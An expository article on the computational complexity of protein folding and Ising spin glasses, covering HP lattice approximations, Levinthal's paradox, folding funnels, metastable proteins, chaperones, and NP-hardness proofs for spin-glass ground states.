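On the cubic lattice, each H bead can have up to four contacts, so the limit is 4X contacts. Hart folds the two columns back and forth into parallel layers, where most of the selected beads touch three partners instead of one. This gives about 3X/2 contacts, or 3/8 of the limit. Both guarantees apply to chains with many H beads, and the methods take about three steps per bead.

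Later improvements on these two lattices have been modest. Alantha Newman raised the guarantee on the square lattice from 1/4 to 1/3 in 2002, and in 2004 she and Matthias Ruhl raised it on the cubic lattice from 0.375 to 0.37501. Triangular lattices don't have the chessboard restriction, and Agarwala and colleagues obtained guarantees of 6/11 in two dimensions and 3/5 in three. *Invariant Patterns in Crystal Lattices* (Hart and Istrail, 2000) extended approximation methods to a wide range of lattices.

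How close an approximation can get depends partly on whether one counts losses or contacts. Crescenzi and colleagues reported that minimising losses in three dimensions is complete for the class MAX SNP. This implies that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the minimum. A close approximation is easier when counting contacts, because a large core has many contacts and few losses. The cube of 54,872 beads has 160,284 neighbouring pairs, so a fold could lose hundreds of contacts and still be within 1% of the best. A guarantee of 3/8 is therefore of little use for predicting a protein's shape, though it does give an upper bound on the lowest energy.

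### Unique ground states and solver records

Most HP chains, like PHHPHHPH, have several ground states. Gellersen, Irbäck and colleagues (2026) report in *Penalty-free quantum optimization applied to lattice protein folding* that exhaustive searches found a unique ground state on the square lattice for only about 2% of sequences with up to 30 beads. A typical working protein has one native state, so it more closely resembles this 2%. The NP-hardness theorems cover all sequences, and the problem may be easier when restricted to those with a unique ground state. Finding a sequence to suit a given shape is a separate problem, which Pierce and Winfree (2002) proved NP-hard in *Protein Design is NP-hard*.

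Recent programs can find ground states for chains of several dozen beads. Khandoker and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the direction of each step along the chain, while gradually lowering a setting that acts like temperature. The network found optimal folds for two-dimensional test chains of up to 60 beads. A chain of 60 beads has more than 10^24 possible shapes. The best earlier program based on reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, had reached 50 beads.

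Earlier programs had already folded HP-model chains of at least 60 beads. Hart noted in 1995 that Unger and Moult had folded a 60-bead chain on the square lattice with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines good folds. It needed about 200,000 energy evaluations. In three dimensions, a program published by Rolf Backofen and Sebastian Will in 2006 can find provably optimal folds for chains of more than 100 beads. It first computes the most compact possible cores and then threads the chain through them. The neural network's result therefore shows the progress of one general-purpose method, but gives little information about the longest chains that a specialised program can solve.

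Quantum methods are much further behind. Gellersen and colleagues simulated a quantum algorithm on an ordinary computer and could run it in full only for chains of up to about six beads. By optimising a small part of the fold at a time, with no more than 26 quantum bits, they found the ground state of every test chain, up to 14 beads, though the success rate fell as the chains grew longer. They confirmed their answers by checking every possible fold on an ordinary computer, which is still feasible at 14 beads.

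### Properties of proteins that a method could exploit

As far as Ngo and Marks knew, every existing energy-minimising program was general enough to accept their artificial chains. An efficient method for proteins would have to exploit some property that those chains lack. That property could not simply be realistic bond lengths and angles, because the chains already used values normal for organic molecules.

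Ngo and Marks suggested compactness as a candidate. Proteins contain only very small cavities, which rules out the vast majority of the shapes a chain could otherwise take, but Ngo and Marks did not know whether compactness also made the search easier.

The proof by Berger and Leighton suggests that the lowest-energy fold can be hard to find even when it has a compact core. Deciding whether the H beads in their sequences can form a perfect cube is NP-complete. But Berger and Leighton designed those sequences to encode packing puzzles. An efficient method could still exist for natural proteins, if their sequences have some property that makes the lowest-energy folds easier to find.

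## Real proteins: fast folding, selected sequences and metastable shapes

In the 1960s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 amino acids, in a test tube and then removed the chemicals that had unfolded it. The enzyme folded again and regained its activity. Eight of its amino acids are cysteines, which bond in pairs, and the chain recovered the right pairing out of 105 possible ones. Nothing else from the cell was present, so the sequence had to determine the shape. Anfinsen explained this with the thermodynamic hypothesis, summarised in *Local Order in the Unfolded State*, that the native state has the lowest free energy and a chain folds because it moves towards that minimum.

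The lattice proofs make it doubtful that every chain could do this quickly. The biologist Cyrus Levinthal raised an earlier objection based only on the number of shapes a chain can take.

### Levinthal's count and a small energy bias

*Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) gives a standard version of the count. A chain of 101 amino acids has 100 bonds between neighbours, so if each bond has three possible states, the chain has 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, shapes. At 10^13 shapes a second, trying them all would take about 10^27 years. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. *The Levinthal paradox* (Karplus, 1997) starts from 10^70 shapes for 100 amino acids and arrives at 10^52 years. Measured folding times range from microseconds to hours, according to *Life in Phases*.

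Levinthal concluded that a protein does not have time to find its state of lowest free energy and must instead follow a particular pathway to its final shape. Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues object in *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* that, by the same argument, crystals could not form. Levinthal's argument treats the energy landscape as a flat golf course with a single hole and no slope to indicate the hole's direction.

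Zwanzig and colleagues calculated how a small energy bias against incorrect bonds affects folding time. In their model, each bond is either correct, as in the native state, or incorrect in one of ν ways, and an incorrect bond has an extra energy U. The bonds switch independently. An incorrect bond becomes correct at rate k₁, a correct bond becomes incorrect at rate k₀, and the ratio K = k₀/k₁ equals ν e^(−U/kT). For a chain of N bonds, the average time until all are correct at once is approximately (1/Nk₀)(1 + K)^N.

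With no energy penalty, K equals ν and the formula contains Levinthal's full count of (ν + 1)^N shapes. Zwanzig and colleagues took 100 bonds, two incorrect states per bond and a k₁ of a billion per second. With these values the formula gives:

| Penalty for an incorrect bond | Average time to reach the native state |
|---|---|
| none | 8 × 10^28 years |
| 1 kT | 400,000 years |
| 2 kT | 1 second |
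| 3 kT | 1.3 microseconds |

A penalty of 2 kT lowers the effective number of states per bond from 3 to 1.27, so a chain of 100 bonds has only 1.27^100, or about 2.5 × 10^10, effective states. The chain can fold without passing through most of its shapes because it spends little time in those with many incorrect bonds.

Rose, in *Protein folding*, regards this as a satisfactory answer to Levinthal. It does answer the counting argument, but it does not explain how a real protein folds. With a penalty of 2 kT, about 21 of the 100 bonds are incorrect at a typical moment, and the chain leaves the fully correct shape about 40 picoseconds after reaching it. The time needed to reach that shape still grows exponentially with chain length. A chain of 300 bonds would need about 6 × 10^12 years at 2 kT, though only 80 seconds at 3 kT.

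More importantly, each bond in this model has a correct state that doesn't depend on the others, so a computer could find the ground state by setting the bonds one at a time. Karplus notes that protein folding would not be NP-hard if each amino acid could find its native arrangement independently, or if only near neighbours along the chain interacted. Zwanzig and colleagues left out the interactions between distant parts of the chain that make the problem hard.

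In *Solution of Levinthal’s Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*, Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020) review an estimate of how long proteins take to fold. It assumes that the native state is clearly the most stable and that a folded region grows inside the unfolded chain. Amino acids at the edge of this region lack some of their stabilising contacts, so the barrier to folding grows with the region's surface. For a chain of L amino acids, the surface grows as L^(2/3) and the folding time is roughly 10 nanoseconds × e^(cL^(2/3)), where c depends on the protein's shape and lies between about 0.5 and 1.5. For 100 amino acids, this gives about half a millisecond if c is 0.5 and about 20 seconds if c is 1. The folding time grows faster than any polynomial in L but slower than exponentially.

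### Frustration and the folding funnel

When distant parts of a chain interact, a change that improves one contact can spoil another. Physicists call a system frustrated if its interactions cannot all be satisfied at once. Their standard example is the spin glass, a magnet with a random mixture of atom pairs, some of which have lower energy when their spins point the same way and others when their spins point in opposite directions.

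Bryngelson and Wolynes (1987) applied the theory of spin glasses to proteins in *Spin glasses and the statistical mechanics of protein folding*. In their model, each amino acid has one native state and about ten others. They drew the energies of non-native interactions at random, because changing one amino acid's state can bring quite different parts of the chain together. They assumed that all native interactions are stronger than the average non-native one. They called this the principle of minimal frustration and based it on the observation that the parts of a folded protein fit together with little conflict.

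The model chain can be unfolded, folded or frozen in a misfolded state. In the frozen phase, each molecule is stuck in one shape, but the shape varies from molecule to molecule. The number of metastable states grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Whether a chain folds or freezes depends on the temperature and on how much stronger its native interactions are than the random ones.

Bryngelson and colleagues compare two 27-bead chains, each made of two kinds of bead, on a cubic lattice. A contact has an energy of −3 between beads of the same kind and −1 between beads of different kinds. The most compact shape is a 3×3×3 cube, which has 28 contacts.

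The first chain's ground state is a cube with 28 strong contacts and a total energy of −84. Most shapes with slightly higher energy closely resemble it. One with an energy of −78, for example, shares 26 of its contacts. The other chain's ground state is a cube that includes four weak contacts and has an energy of −76. A shape with an energy of −72 shares only nine contacts with it. If the chain falls into that shape, it has to undo most of its structure before it can reach the ground state. In simulations, only the first chain folded well.

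The landscape of a chain like the first one is a bumpy funnel. On average, the energy falls as the chain becomes more like its native state. Dill and Chan (1997), in *From Levinthal to pathways to funnels*, describe folding as a parallel flow of many molecules, which can take different routes to the same shape.

The theory also gives a measure of how far the native state's energy must lie below those of other shapes. Bryngelson and colleagues estimate that a chain has about 1.5 compact shapes per amino acid, or 1.5^100 ≈ 4 × 10^17 shapes for 100 amino acids. If the energies of these shapes follow a bell curve, the lowest will lie about nine standard deviations below the average, with many structurally unrelated shapes just above it, as in a typical random sequence.

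As the temperature falls, the chain freezes into one of these low-energy shapes when kT reaches about 0.11 standard deviations. If the chain also has a native state 12 standard deviations below the average energy, that state becomes more stable than all the misfolded compact shapes combined at a kT of about 0.25 standard deviations. This is more than twice the freezing point, so the chain can fold while it still has enough thermal energy to escape from traps. If the native state were only nine standard deviations below the average, the two temperatures would coincide, and the chain would freeze just as folding became favourable.

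### The energy gap as a test of foldability

Sali, Shakhnovich and Karplus (1994), in *Kinetics of protein folding*, tested what makes a chain foldable by simulating 200 sequences, each a chain of 27 beads on a cubic lattice with randomly chosen interactions. They found each chain's native state by listing every fully compact shape and choosing the one with the lowest energy. They then simulated folding by the Monte Carlo method, which tries small random changes to the chain. It always accepts changes that lower the energy, and it accepts others with a probability that falls the more they raise the energy.

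Karplus reports that at least 30 of the 200 sequences folded quickly, in on the order of 5 × 10^7 steps, although a chain of this length has about 10^16 shapes. At low temperatures, a chain first collapsed into a compact tangle without becoming much more like its native state. It then searched slowly through compact shapes until it reached one of about a thousand transition states, from which it folded quickly. Collapse removed most of the possible shapes, and a random search among the rest could find one of the many ways into the native state, so the chain folded without a smooth funnel guiding it the whole way.

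Sali and colleagues compared the sequences that folded with those that did not. The sequences that folded were those whose native state was a pronounced energy minimum, well below the other shapes. They concluded that, in their model, this condition was necessary and sufficient for fast folding. A chain with such a minimum has a native state that is stable even at temperatures high enough for the chain to keep moving. Several properties that other researchers had thought necessary made no essential difference, including helices or sheets in the native state, contacts between beads close together along the chain, and a large number of low-energy shapes similar to the native one.

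*Factors governing the foldability of proteins* disputes this. In its simulations, a chain's folding time did not correlate usefully with the energy gap between its native state and the next-lowest state. Folding time depended instead on the difference between the temperature at which the chain collapses, Tθ, and the temperature at which it takes its native shape, Tf. As this difference rose from 0.1 to 0.7 of Tθ, folding slowed by five to six orders of magnitude.

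Part of the disagreement may come from different ways of measuring the gap. In the example of Bryngelson and colleagues, the good folder's ground state and the shape just above it have nearly all their contacts in common. A small gap between them doesn't hinder folding, because the chain can easily move from one to the other. In the theory of Bryngelson and Wolynes, the native state must have a much lower energy than shapes that are quite different from it. Sali and colleagues compared only fully compact shapes, which excludes small variations such as a loose bead at the end of the chain.

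A large energy gap cannot guarantee fast folding on every landscape, because making the hole in a flat golf course deeper does not make it easier to find. The gap works in these models because the energy is a sum over many contacts, so a very low native state usually makes partly native shapes low in energy too. The gap also does not help anyone find an unknown native state, since measuring it requires already knowing the lowest-energy shape.

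The 27-bead chains are also much shorter than most proteins. Dinner, Šali and Karplus (1996), in *The folding mechanism of larger model proteins*, simulated 125-bead chains and found that their folding was more complex. The finding that about one random sequence in seven folds therefore cannot be carried over to proteins of ordinary length.

### Evidence that evolution selected foldable sequences

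Bryngelson and colleagues drew two possible conclusions from the NP-hardness results. Either natural proteins fold to a shape that is not their global minimum, or evolution has selected sequences that can reach their global minimum in a reasonable time. They noted that the proofs alone cannot show which is correct.

One way to look for the effects of selection is to study proteins that did not evolve. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used a computer to design Top7, a small protein with a fold not known in nature. Watters and colleagues (2007), in *The highly cooperative folding of small naturally occurring proteins*, measured how it folds. Natural proteins of similar size usually fold cooperatively, so a molecule is either folded or unfolded and spends almost no time in between. Top7 folded in at least three phases. It also had a non-native shape that was stable at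 equilibrium, and several of its fragments were stable on their own. Watters and colleagues concluded that smooth landscapes are not a general property of chains with a stable fold and are probably a product of natural selection.

Cells usually destroy incomplete proteins, but a fragment with a stable shape can escape destruction and cause damage. When the bacterium *E. coli* produces Top7, it also mistakenly makes a fragment of the protein's last 49 amino acids, which accumulates at high levels according to Proteopedia. Selection against stable fragments could have made natural proteins cooperative even if folding speed had no effect on survival.

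Other designed proteins suggest that selection for folding speed has had little effect. Baker's laboratory also redesigned the sequences of four natural proteins while keeping their shapes, and three of the new versions folded much faster than the originals. A natural protein rebuilt mostly from a few kinds of amino acid also folded faster. *Evolving folding* explains that, before the Top7 study, rapid folding in heavily modified proteins had suggested that cooperative folding might need no selection. But those proteins kept shapes that evolution had already produced, and some shapes are easier to fold into than others.

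The same point limits what we can conclude from Top7. It differs from natural proteins in its shape as well as its history, and that shape may be difficult to fold cooperatively whatever the sequence. Baker's laboratory later developed rules for choosing shapes whose local structure favours the intended fold, and many proteins designed by these rules are extremely stable. One of them, Di-III_14, appeared to fold in a single step when researchers unfolded it with one chemical, but measurements in water revealed many partly unfolded states that took seconds or longer to change into one another. Good design can therefore produce a fast folder without evolution, but a protein that looks cooperative in one test may have a rougher energy landscape than that test reveals.

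Bryngelson and colleagues cite experiments in which random and designed chains usually had several folded structures instead of one. However, researchers found that many random chains of 71 amino acids, with about the same average composition as natural proteins, were compact, contained helices or sheets, and unfolded cooperatively. These properties are evidently common without selection, but they do not show that a chain has the single well-defined shape that most natural proteins need and the lattice models test for.

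Natural selection has not removed all frustration either. *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* points out that proteins evolved to function as well as to fold. An enzyme may need a charged group where it makes the fold less stable, or a loop that moves between two positions.

Most random chains probably lack a unique and reliable fold, so evolution must have selected for sequences that have one. It may also have selected for cooperative folding, though much of the evidence comes from a single designed protein. There is little evidence that evolution has made proteins fold as fast as they can.

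### Working shapes that are not the lowest in free energy

Some proteins function in a metastable state. The best-measured example is alpha-lytic protease, an enzyme that a soil bacterium releases to digest other proteins. Salimi, Ho and Agard (2010) report in *Unfolding Simulations Reveal the Mechanism of Extreme Unfolding Cooperativity* that half the molecules of the native enzyme unfold in about a year. Without help, half the unfolded molecules would take about 1,800 years to fold.

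The ratio of these times gives the difference in free energy between the native and unfolded states. Unfolding is about 1,800 times faster than folding, so at equilibrium only about one molecule in 1,800 would be in the native state. The native state is therefore higher in free energy by kT ln 1,800, or about 7.5 kT (4 kilocalories per mole). *Unfolded conformations of alpha-lytic protease are more stable than its native state* (1998) puts the barrier to folding above 26 kilocalories per mole, or about 44 kT at room temperature. Both the fully unfolded chain and a partly folded intermediate are more stable than the native state.

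The bacterium makes the enzyme with an extra section, the pro region, which speeds up folding by nine orders of magnitude, from 1,800 years to about a minute. The pro region stabilises the transition state and binds tightly to the folded enzyme, so folding is downhill in free energy while the pro region is present. The finished enzyme then digests the pro region. The remaining chain is no longer in its most stable shape, but it takes about a year to cross the barrier out of it.

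This arrangement helps the enzyme survive among other protein-cutting enzymes, which attack chains that unfold even partly. Salimi and colleagues report that under such conditions these enzymes destroy trypsin, a related but thermodynamically stable enzyme, up to 100 times faster than they destroy this one. Cunningham, Jaswal and colleagues (1999) argue in *Kinetic stability as a mechanism for protease longevity* that evolution could improve the native state in this way because the pro region meant that it no longer had to be the most stable state. *Comprehensive analysis of protein folding activation thermodynamics reveals a universal behavior*, by Jaswal, Truhlar and colleagues, describes a second bacterial protease, SGPB, that also depends on a pro region and owes its apparent stability to a high barrier.

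Serpins, a large family of proteins that includes many in human blood, store energy in a metastable shape. When a serpin blocks a protease, the protease first cuts an exposed loop on the serpin. The loop then snaps into a sheet in the body of the serpin, pulling the protease with it and deforming it. The energy for this comes from the difference in energy between the metastable shape and a more stable one in which the loop is already inside the sheet.

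One serpin, PAI-1, changes into its more stable, inactive shape by itself within a few hours at body temperature. If researchers unfold the inactive protein and let it fold again, it returns to the active shape. Unlike alpha-lytic protease, it needs no pro region to do this. The chain thus reaches the less stable shape first, which is direct evidence that the folding process, and not the lowest free energy, can determine a protein's shape.

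The prion protein is a less clear case. Its normal form is a single molecule with several helices, while in its disease form many copies stack into fibres made largely of sheets. These fibres convert normal copies that touch them. Prion diseases such as Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease can take years or decades to appear, so a high barrier evidently separates the normal shape from the disease form. But the disease form consists of many chains, so its stability does not show that a single prion protein, on its own, has a shape with lower free energy than the normal one.

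The same distinction applies to amyloid, the general name for fibres of this kind. Amyloid forms in Alzheimer's disease and several other illnesses, but many proteins unrelated to disease, such as myoglobin, also form it in the laboratory when heat or acid partly unfolds them. The structure depends largely on hydrogen bonds between the backbones of neighbouring chains, and all proteins have the same backbone.

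Whether amyloid is more stable than the dissolved protein depends on the concentration. A chain that joins a fibre loses the freedom to move through the solution, and this loss of entropy is larger when the solution is dilute. Fibres dissolve below c*, the concentration at which joining and leaving balance. At a concentration c, each chain lowers its free energy by kT ln(c/c*) when it joins. At 100 times c*, this is about 4.6 kT, or 2.7 kilocalories per mole.

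A protein above this concentration may stay dissolved for a long time, because the first few chains have to come together before a fibre can grow, and this step is slow. A very concentrated sugar solution can similarly stay liquid until someone drops in a crystal. Some natural proteins may therefore be metastable in the cell even if each has the lowest free energy available to a single chain. The lattice proofs of NP-hardness also concern single chains, so we cannot infer from amyloid whether proteins solve the problem those proofs describe.

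### What chaperones do

Cells contain chaperones, proteins that help other proteins fold. The best-known bacterial chaperone, GroEL, is a barrel that encloses an unfolded chain for several seconds and keeps it from sticking to other chains. Other chaperones hold exposed hydrophobic stretches until the chain is ready to fold, or pull apart chains that have clumped together. Many chaperones use ATP, the cell's chemical fuel.

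Chaperones of this general kind do not specify a protein's final shape. The same GroEL barrel helps proteins of many different shapes to fold, and most small proteins can fold without it, as ribonuclease did in Anfinsen's test tube. The pro region of alpha-lytic protease, by contrast, acts on one particular protein and lowers the barrier to one shape.

A chaperone can also release a chain from a trap by partly unfolding it and letting it refold. If a chain reaches its native state in 5% of attempts, it needs 20 on average. But if it succeeds only once in 10^20 attempts, repeated attempts are useless. Chaperones therefore extend the range of sequences that a cell can use, but they don't make hard sequences easy in general.

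Chaperones affect the argument from thermodynamics in one way. Because they use fuel, they can keep more of a protein in its native state than there would be at equilibrium. A protein in a living cell may therefore hold a shape that is not the most stable one only because the cell keeps restoring it.

### How common easy sequences and metastable shapes are

For small proteins, the evidence favours Anfinsen's hypothesis. *Life in Phases* cites as evidence the fact that chains reach the same native structure from different starting states, both in cells and in test tubes. If folding often ended in the nearest local minimum, different starting shapes should lead to different final structures.

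This evidence does not quite show that the native state is the global minimum, because experiments can compare it only with states that the chain reaches, such as the unfolded state. There might be another compact shape with lower free energy that these experiments would not detect, because the barrier to it is too high to cross in the time available. PAI-1, for example, takes a few hours to form its more stable shape. If that took a thousand years, PAI-1 would look like an ordinary protein.

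Bryngelson and Wolynes warned in 1987 that robust, easily folded proteins are the easiest to study. Large proteins more often clump together or fail to refold after heating than small ones do, and many have several parts that fold separately. The reliable refolding of small proteins may therefore overstate how reliably proteins in general refold.

Only a minority of proteins are known to be metastable as single chains, but they include at least two bacterial proteases with pro regions and many serpins. Metastability protects the proteases from digestion and stores energy in the serpins. Many more proteins may be metastable with respect to amyloid, but finding out how many would require comparing each protein's concentration in the cell with its own c*.

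A protein can also have both a sequence that folds easily and a metastable shape. A chain folds fast if its landscape slopes towards a low-energy state that it can reach, which need not be the lowest. Natural selection acts on the shapes that proteins take during an organism's life, so it can favour a sequence that folds quickly and stays folded, but it cannot favour a global minimum over a local one that lasts for centuries. Selection for foldability probably explains why most small proteins fold fast. Their native states are probably global minima in many cases, but only the fast folding is directly observable.

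Aaronson likewise thinks proteins probably evolved to avoid local optima, since a protein that folded unpredictably could harm the organism that relied on it. He treats prions as an exception. He adds that an artificial protein built to encode a hard satisfiability puzzle would not have gone through this selection, so there would be no particular reason for it to fold as quickly or reliably as a natural one.

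## Spin glasses: when the ground state can be computed

The classic spin glass is copper or gold in which a few per cent of the atoms are magnetic, such as manganese in copper or iron in gold. The magnetic atoms influence one another through the metal's electrons, and the distance between two of them determines whether they tend to point in the same direction or in opposite directions. Because the magnetic atoms sit at random places, the alloy contains both kinds of pair.

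Bryngelson and Wolynes borrowed their theory of folding from simplified models of such alloys. In the standard model, which Samuel Edwards and Philip Anderson proposed in 1975, a spin sits at every point of a lattice and interacts only with its nearest neighbours. Each spin can point only up (s = +1) or down (s = −1), as in the model of magnetism that the physicist Ernst Ising studied in the 1920s. The energy is

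E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σ hᵢ sᵢ

The first sum runs over all pairs of neighbours i and j, and Jᵢⱼ is the coupling, or bond, between them. A positive bond favours equal spins and a negative bond favours opposite ones. A satisfied bond contributes −|Jᵢⱼ| to the energy and a broken bond contributes +|Jᵢⱼ|. In the second sum, hᵢ is the applied magnetic field at site i. In the Edwards–Anderson model the couplings are random, for example +1 or −1 with equal probability, and they stay fixed while the spins change.

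### A frustrated square

Take four spins at the corners of a square, with three bonds of +1, one bond of −1 and no field. The energy would be −4 if every bond could be satisfied, but satisfying the three positive bonds makes all four spins equal, which breaks the negative bond.

Every other arrangement also breaks at least one bond. Each spin appears in two bonds, so the product of all four terms Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ equals the product of the couplings, which is −1. The number of broken bonds must therefore be odd. With one broken bond, the energy is −2. Any of the four bonds can be the broken one, and reversing all the spins leaves the energy unchanged, so 8 of the 16 configurations are ground states. The other 8 break three bonds and have an energy of +2. A square with four positive bonds has only two ground states, all up and all down, with an energy of −4.

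The same argument applies to any face of a lattice. A face is frustrated if it has an odd number of negative bonds, and then at least one of its bonds must break. Each bond inside the sheet borders two faces, so the choice of which bond to break in one face affects the neighboring face.

### Pairing the frustrated faces

For a flat lattice without a magnetic field, a computer can make all these choices in polynomial time. *Exact Ground States of Large Two-Dimensional Planar Ising Spin Glasses* (2008) reviews the method, which goes back to Bieche and colleagues. Drawing a short line across every broken bond connects the faces on either side of it. A frustrated face has an odd number of these lines and any other face has an even number, so the lines join into paths that end only at frustrated faces. Each path raises the energy by twice the total strength of the bonds it crosses. The ground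 state therefore connects the frustrated faces in pairs using the paths with the lowest total bond strength.

Suppose all bonds have strength 1, and four frustrated faces lie in one row of a large lattice, in columns 1, 4, 5 and 8. Pairing the two closest faces, 4 and 5, breaks one bond, but pairing 1 with 8 then breaks seven more, for a total of eight. Pairing 1 with 4 and 5 with 8 breaks only six. Finding the pairing that breaks the fewest bonds is a minimum-weight perfect matching problem, which Jack Edmonds's blossom algorithm solves in time polynomial in the number of faces.

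The paths are easy to turn back into spins. We can fix one spin and work outwards from it. Each bond's sign, and whether a path crosses it, determine whether the next spin is equal or opposite. On a flat lattice, two routes to the same spin always give the same value, because the faces they enclose all have the right number of broken bonds.

*Simulated annealing, optimization, searching for ground states* (Caracciolo, Hartmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that early versions of the method computed the distance between every pair of frustrated faces, which limited them to lattices of about 500 by 500 spins. A later version replaces each lattice point with a cluster of four linked points and needs far fewer links. Researchers have used it to find exact ground states for lattices of 10,000 by 10,000, or 100 million spins. The running time grows roughly as L^2.2 for a lattice of side L, only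 slightly faster than the number of spins, L^2.

If opposite edges of the lattice are joined to form a torus, two routes to the same spin can disagree, because together they may loop around the torus without enclosing any faces. *Matching Kasteleyn Cities for Spin Glass Ground States* (2007) applies matching to a torus, but it finds the lowest energy over four different ways of joining the edges. Caracciolo and colleagues describe a method that avoids this by repeatedly optimising a large flat window of the torus while holding the spins outside it fixed. The probability of finding the true ground state rises with the number of repetitions.

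### Counting with Pfaffians

The partition function of a flat spin glass is also easy to compute, for a related reason. Counting the complete pairings of a network's sites generally means computing a permanent, which is NP-hard, but in a flat network one can replace the permanent with a determinant. For example, the four corners of a square can pair up along its sides in two ways. In the table of links between one pair of opposite corners and the other, all four entries are 1, so the permanent is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 and the determinant is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. Changing one of the 1s to −1 makes the determinant 2, the correct count.

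Pieter Kasteleyn showed in the 1960s that signs can be chosen for any flat network so that all the terms add up in this way. For networks without two distinct kinds of site, the Pfaffian, whose square is a determinant, replaces the determinant. The partition function of a flat Ising model is a weighted sum over sets of closed loops, and enlarging the lattice slightly turns this into a sum over complete pairings. Pfaffians therefore give the exact free energy at any temperature. According to *Computational Complexity for Physicists*, the partition function remains computable in polynomial time on any surface with a fixed number of handles, such as a torus.

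### Barahona's two hardness proofs

Barahona (1982) proved in *On the computational complexity of Ising spin glass models* that finding the ground state is NP-hard in three dimensions and on a planar lattice in a magnetic field.

The three-dimensional proof starts from the maximum cut problem, which is to divide a network's sites into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The problem is NP-hard even when every site has exactly three links. The smallest such network has four sites, all linked to one another. Dividing them into two pairs puts four of the six links between the groups, and no other division does better.

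To translate a network into a magnet, one places its sites on a grid and turns each link into a chain of bonds along the grid. One bond in each chain has a coupling of −1, the rest of the chain has +1, and all bonds outside the chains have 0. If the spins at the two ends of a chain are opposite, the spins between them can satisfy every bond, but if the end spins are equal, the minimum number of broken bonds is one. The up and down spins at the original sites represent the two groups, so a ground state breaks one bond for each link that a maximum cut leaves uncut, which makes two broken bonds for the network of four sites.

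Where two chains would cross, one passes over the other through a second layer of the lattice, so the problem is NP-hard even when the lattice is only two spins thick.

The proof for a flat lattice in a field starts from the problem of finding the largest set of sites in a network with no two linked. This is NP-hard even for flat networks with three links at every site. Suppose every link in such a network has a coupling of −1 and every site has a field h = −1, which favours down spins. With n sites and all spins down, the energy is n/2. Flipping a set of spins up lowers the energy by 4 for each spin in the set and raises it by 4 for each link between two of them.

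If two linked spins are both up, turning one of them down never raises the energy. So some ground state has no two linked spins up, and its up spins form the largest possible set of sites with no two linked. In a triangular prism, for example, n is 6 and the largest set has two sites, one from each triangle, so the lowest energy is 3 − 8 = −5. A computer that could find the ground-state energy of any such magnet could therefore solve the puzzle.

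A magnetic field makes the ground state of a flat lattice hard to compute because the field acts like one extra spin bonded to every site. With that spin added, the network usually can't be drawn without crossing lines, so matching no longer works.

### Where the boundary lies

Frustration matters as much as the shape of the lattice. If all the bonds are positive, a computer can find the ground state in polynomial time in any number of dimensions, even if the bonds have random strengths and the field pulls different spins in different directions. In *Classification on the Computational Complexity of Spin Models*, Zhang (2019) explains this by translating the search for the ground state into the problem of sending as much water as possible through a network of pipes, which fast algorithms can solve.

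| Bonds | Flat network | Non-flat network |
|---|---|---|
| All positive, with or without a field | polynomial | polynomial |
| Some or all negative, no field | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Some or all negative, with a field | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Zhang also lists magnets with identical negative bonds as NP-complete in three dimensions, but his proof allows any nonplanar network. On an ordinary cubic lattice, a chessboard pattern of up and down spins satisfies every negative bond.

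Finding the ground state of a flat lattice can be hard even without a magnetic field if the spins interact in threes. Thomas and Katzgraber (2011), in *Optimizing glassy p-spin models*, proved this by drawing a three-dimensional spin glass on a flat sheet. Many lines cross in the drawing, so they designed a small patch of three-spin couplings that lets two lines cross without affecting each other. N spins in three dimensions become at most about N⁴ spins on the sheet, so the translation takes polynomial time.

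### Istrail's extension, and what it leaves open

In 2000 Sorin Istrail, then at Sandia National Laboratories, extended Barahona's result to every non-flat crystal lattice in two or three dimensions. As *The Ising Model Is NP-Complete* (Cipra, 2000) describes, Istrail defined a network he called the "basic Kuratowskian", a flat grid with some added diagonal bonds that cross. He proved that finding the ground state on this network is NP-complete for couplings of −1, 0 and 1. He then showed that every non-flat lattice contains this network, with some of its bonds stretched into chains. The theorem therefore covers sheets in which spins also interact with their diagonal neighbours.

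Sandia National Laboratories' *Why, in Superbowl of statistical mechanics, famous players could never cross goal* said that in three dimensions "exact solutions can never be found". A US Department of Energy (DOE) summary credited the work with saving scientists from trying "to solve the unsolvable".

Both statements claim too much. Physicists had hoped to find a formula for the three-dimensional version of Ising's original magnet, in which all the bonds are equal and positive, like the one Lars Onsager found for the square lattice in 1944. Istrail's theorem is about magnets in which each bond can be chosen separately. *Holographic Algorithms with Matchgates Capture Precisely Tractable Planar #CSP* (2010) states the result for an arbitrary subgraph of the lattice, since a coupling of 0 deletes a bond. The uniform magnet's ground state is obvious, with all spins equal, and Zhang points out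 that the entire input for a uniform magnet on a fixed lattice is three numbers: the size, the coupling and the field. That is too little to encode a hard problem. The theorem makes it unlikely that a method will work for all couplings, but a formula for the uniform magnet could still exist.

Cipra raised this point at the time and also noted that the proof concerns the worst choice of couplings, so a polynomial-time method could exist for typical random ones.

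### Exact solvers in three dimensions

The best exact method for three-dimensional spin glasses is branch-and-cut. It gives each bond a variable x, which is 1 if the bond's two spins are opposite and 0 if they are equal. The energy is then a weighted sum of these variables. The method temporarily lets each x take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but allows solutions that no arrangement of spins could produce.

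For the frustrated square, the energy is −2 + 2(a + b + c − d), where a, b and c belong to the positive bonds and d to the negative one. The easy version sets d to 1 and the others to 0, which gives an impossible energy of −4. If the two spins on the negative bond are opposite, the path round the other three sides must also contain a pair of opposite spins, so d can't exceed a + b + c. Adding this rule raises the easy version's minimum to −2, which proves that the eight ground states are optimal.

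A large lattice has exponentially many rules of this kind, so the program adds only those that its current solution breaks. If some variables are still fractions when no broken rule can be found, the program chooses one of them and solves the cases x = 0 and x = 1 separately. It stops when the best arrangement found has the same energy as the lower limit. That arrangement is then certain to be a ground state, a guarantee that methods that only search for low energies can't give.

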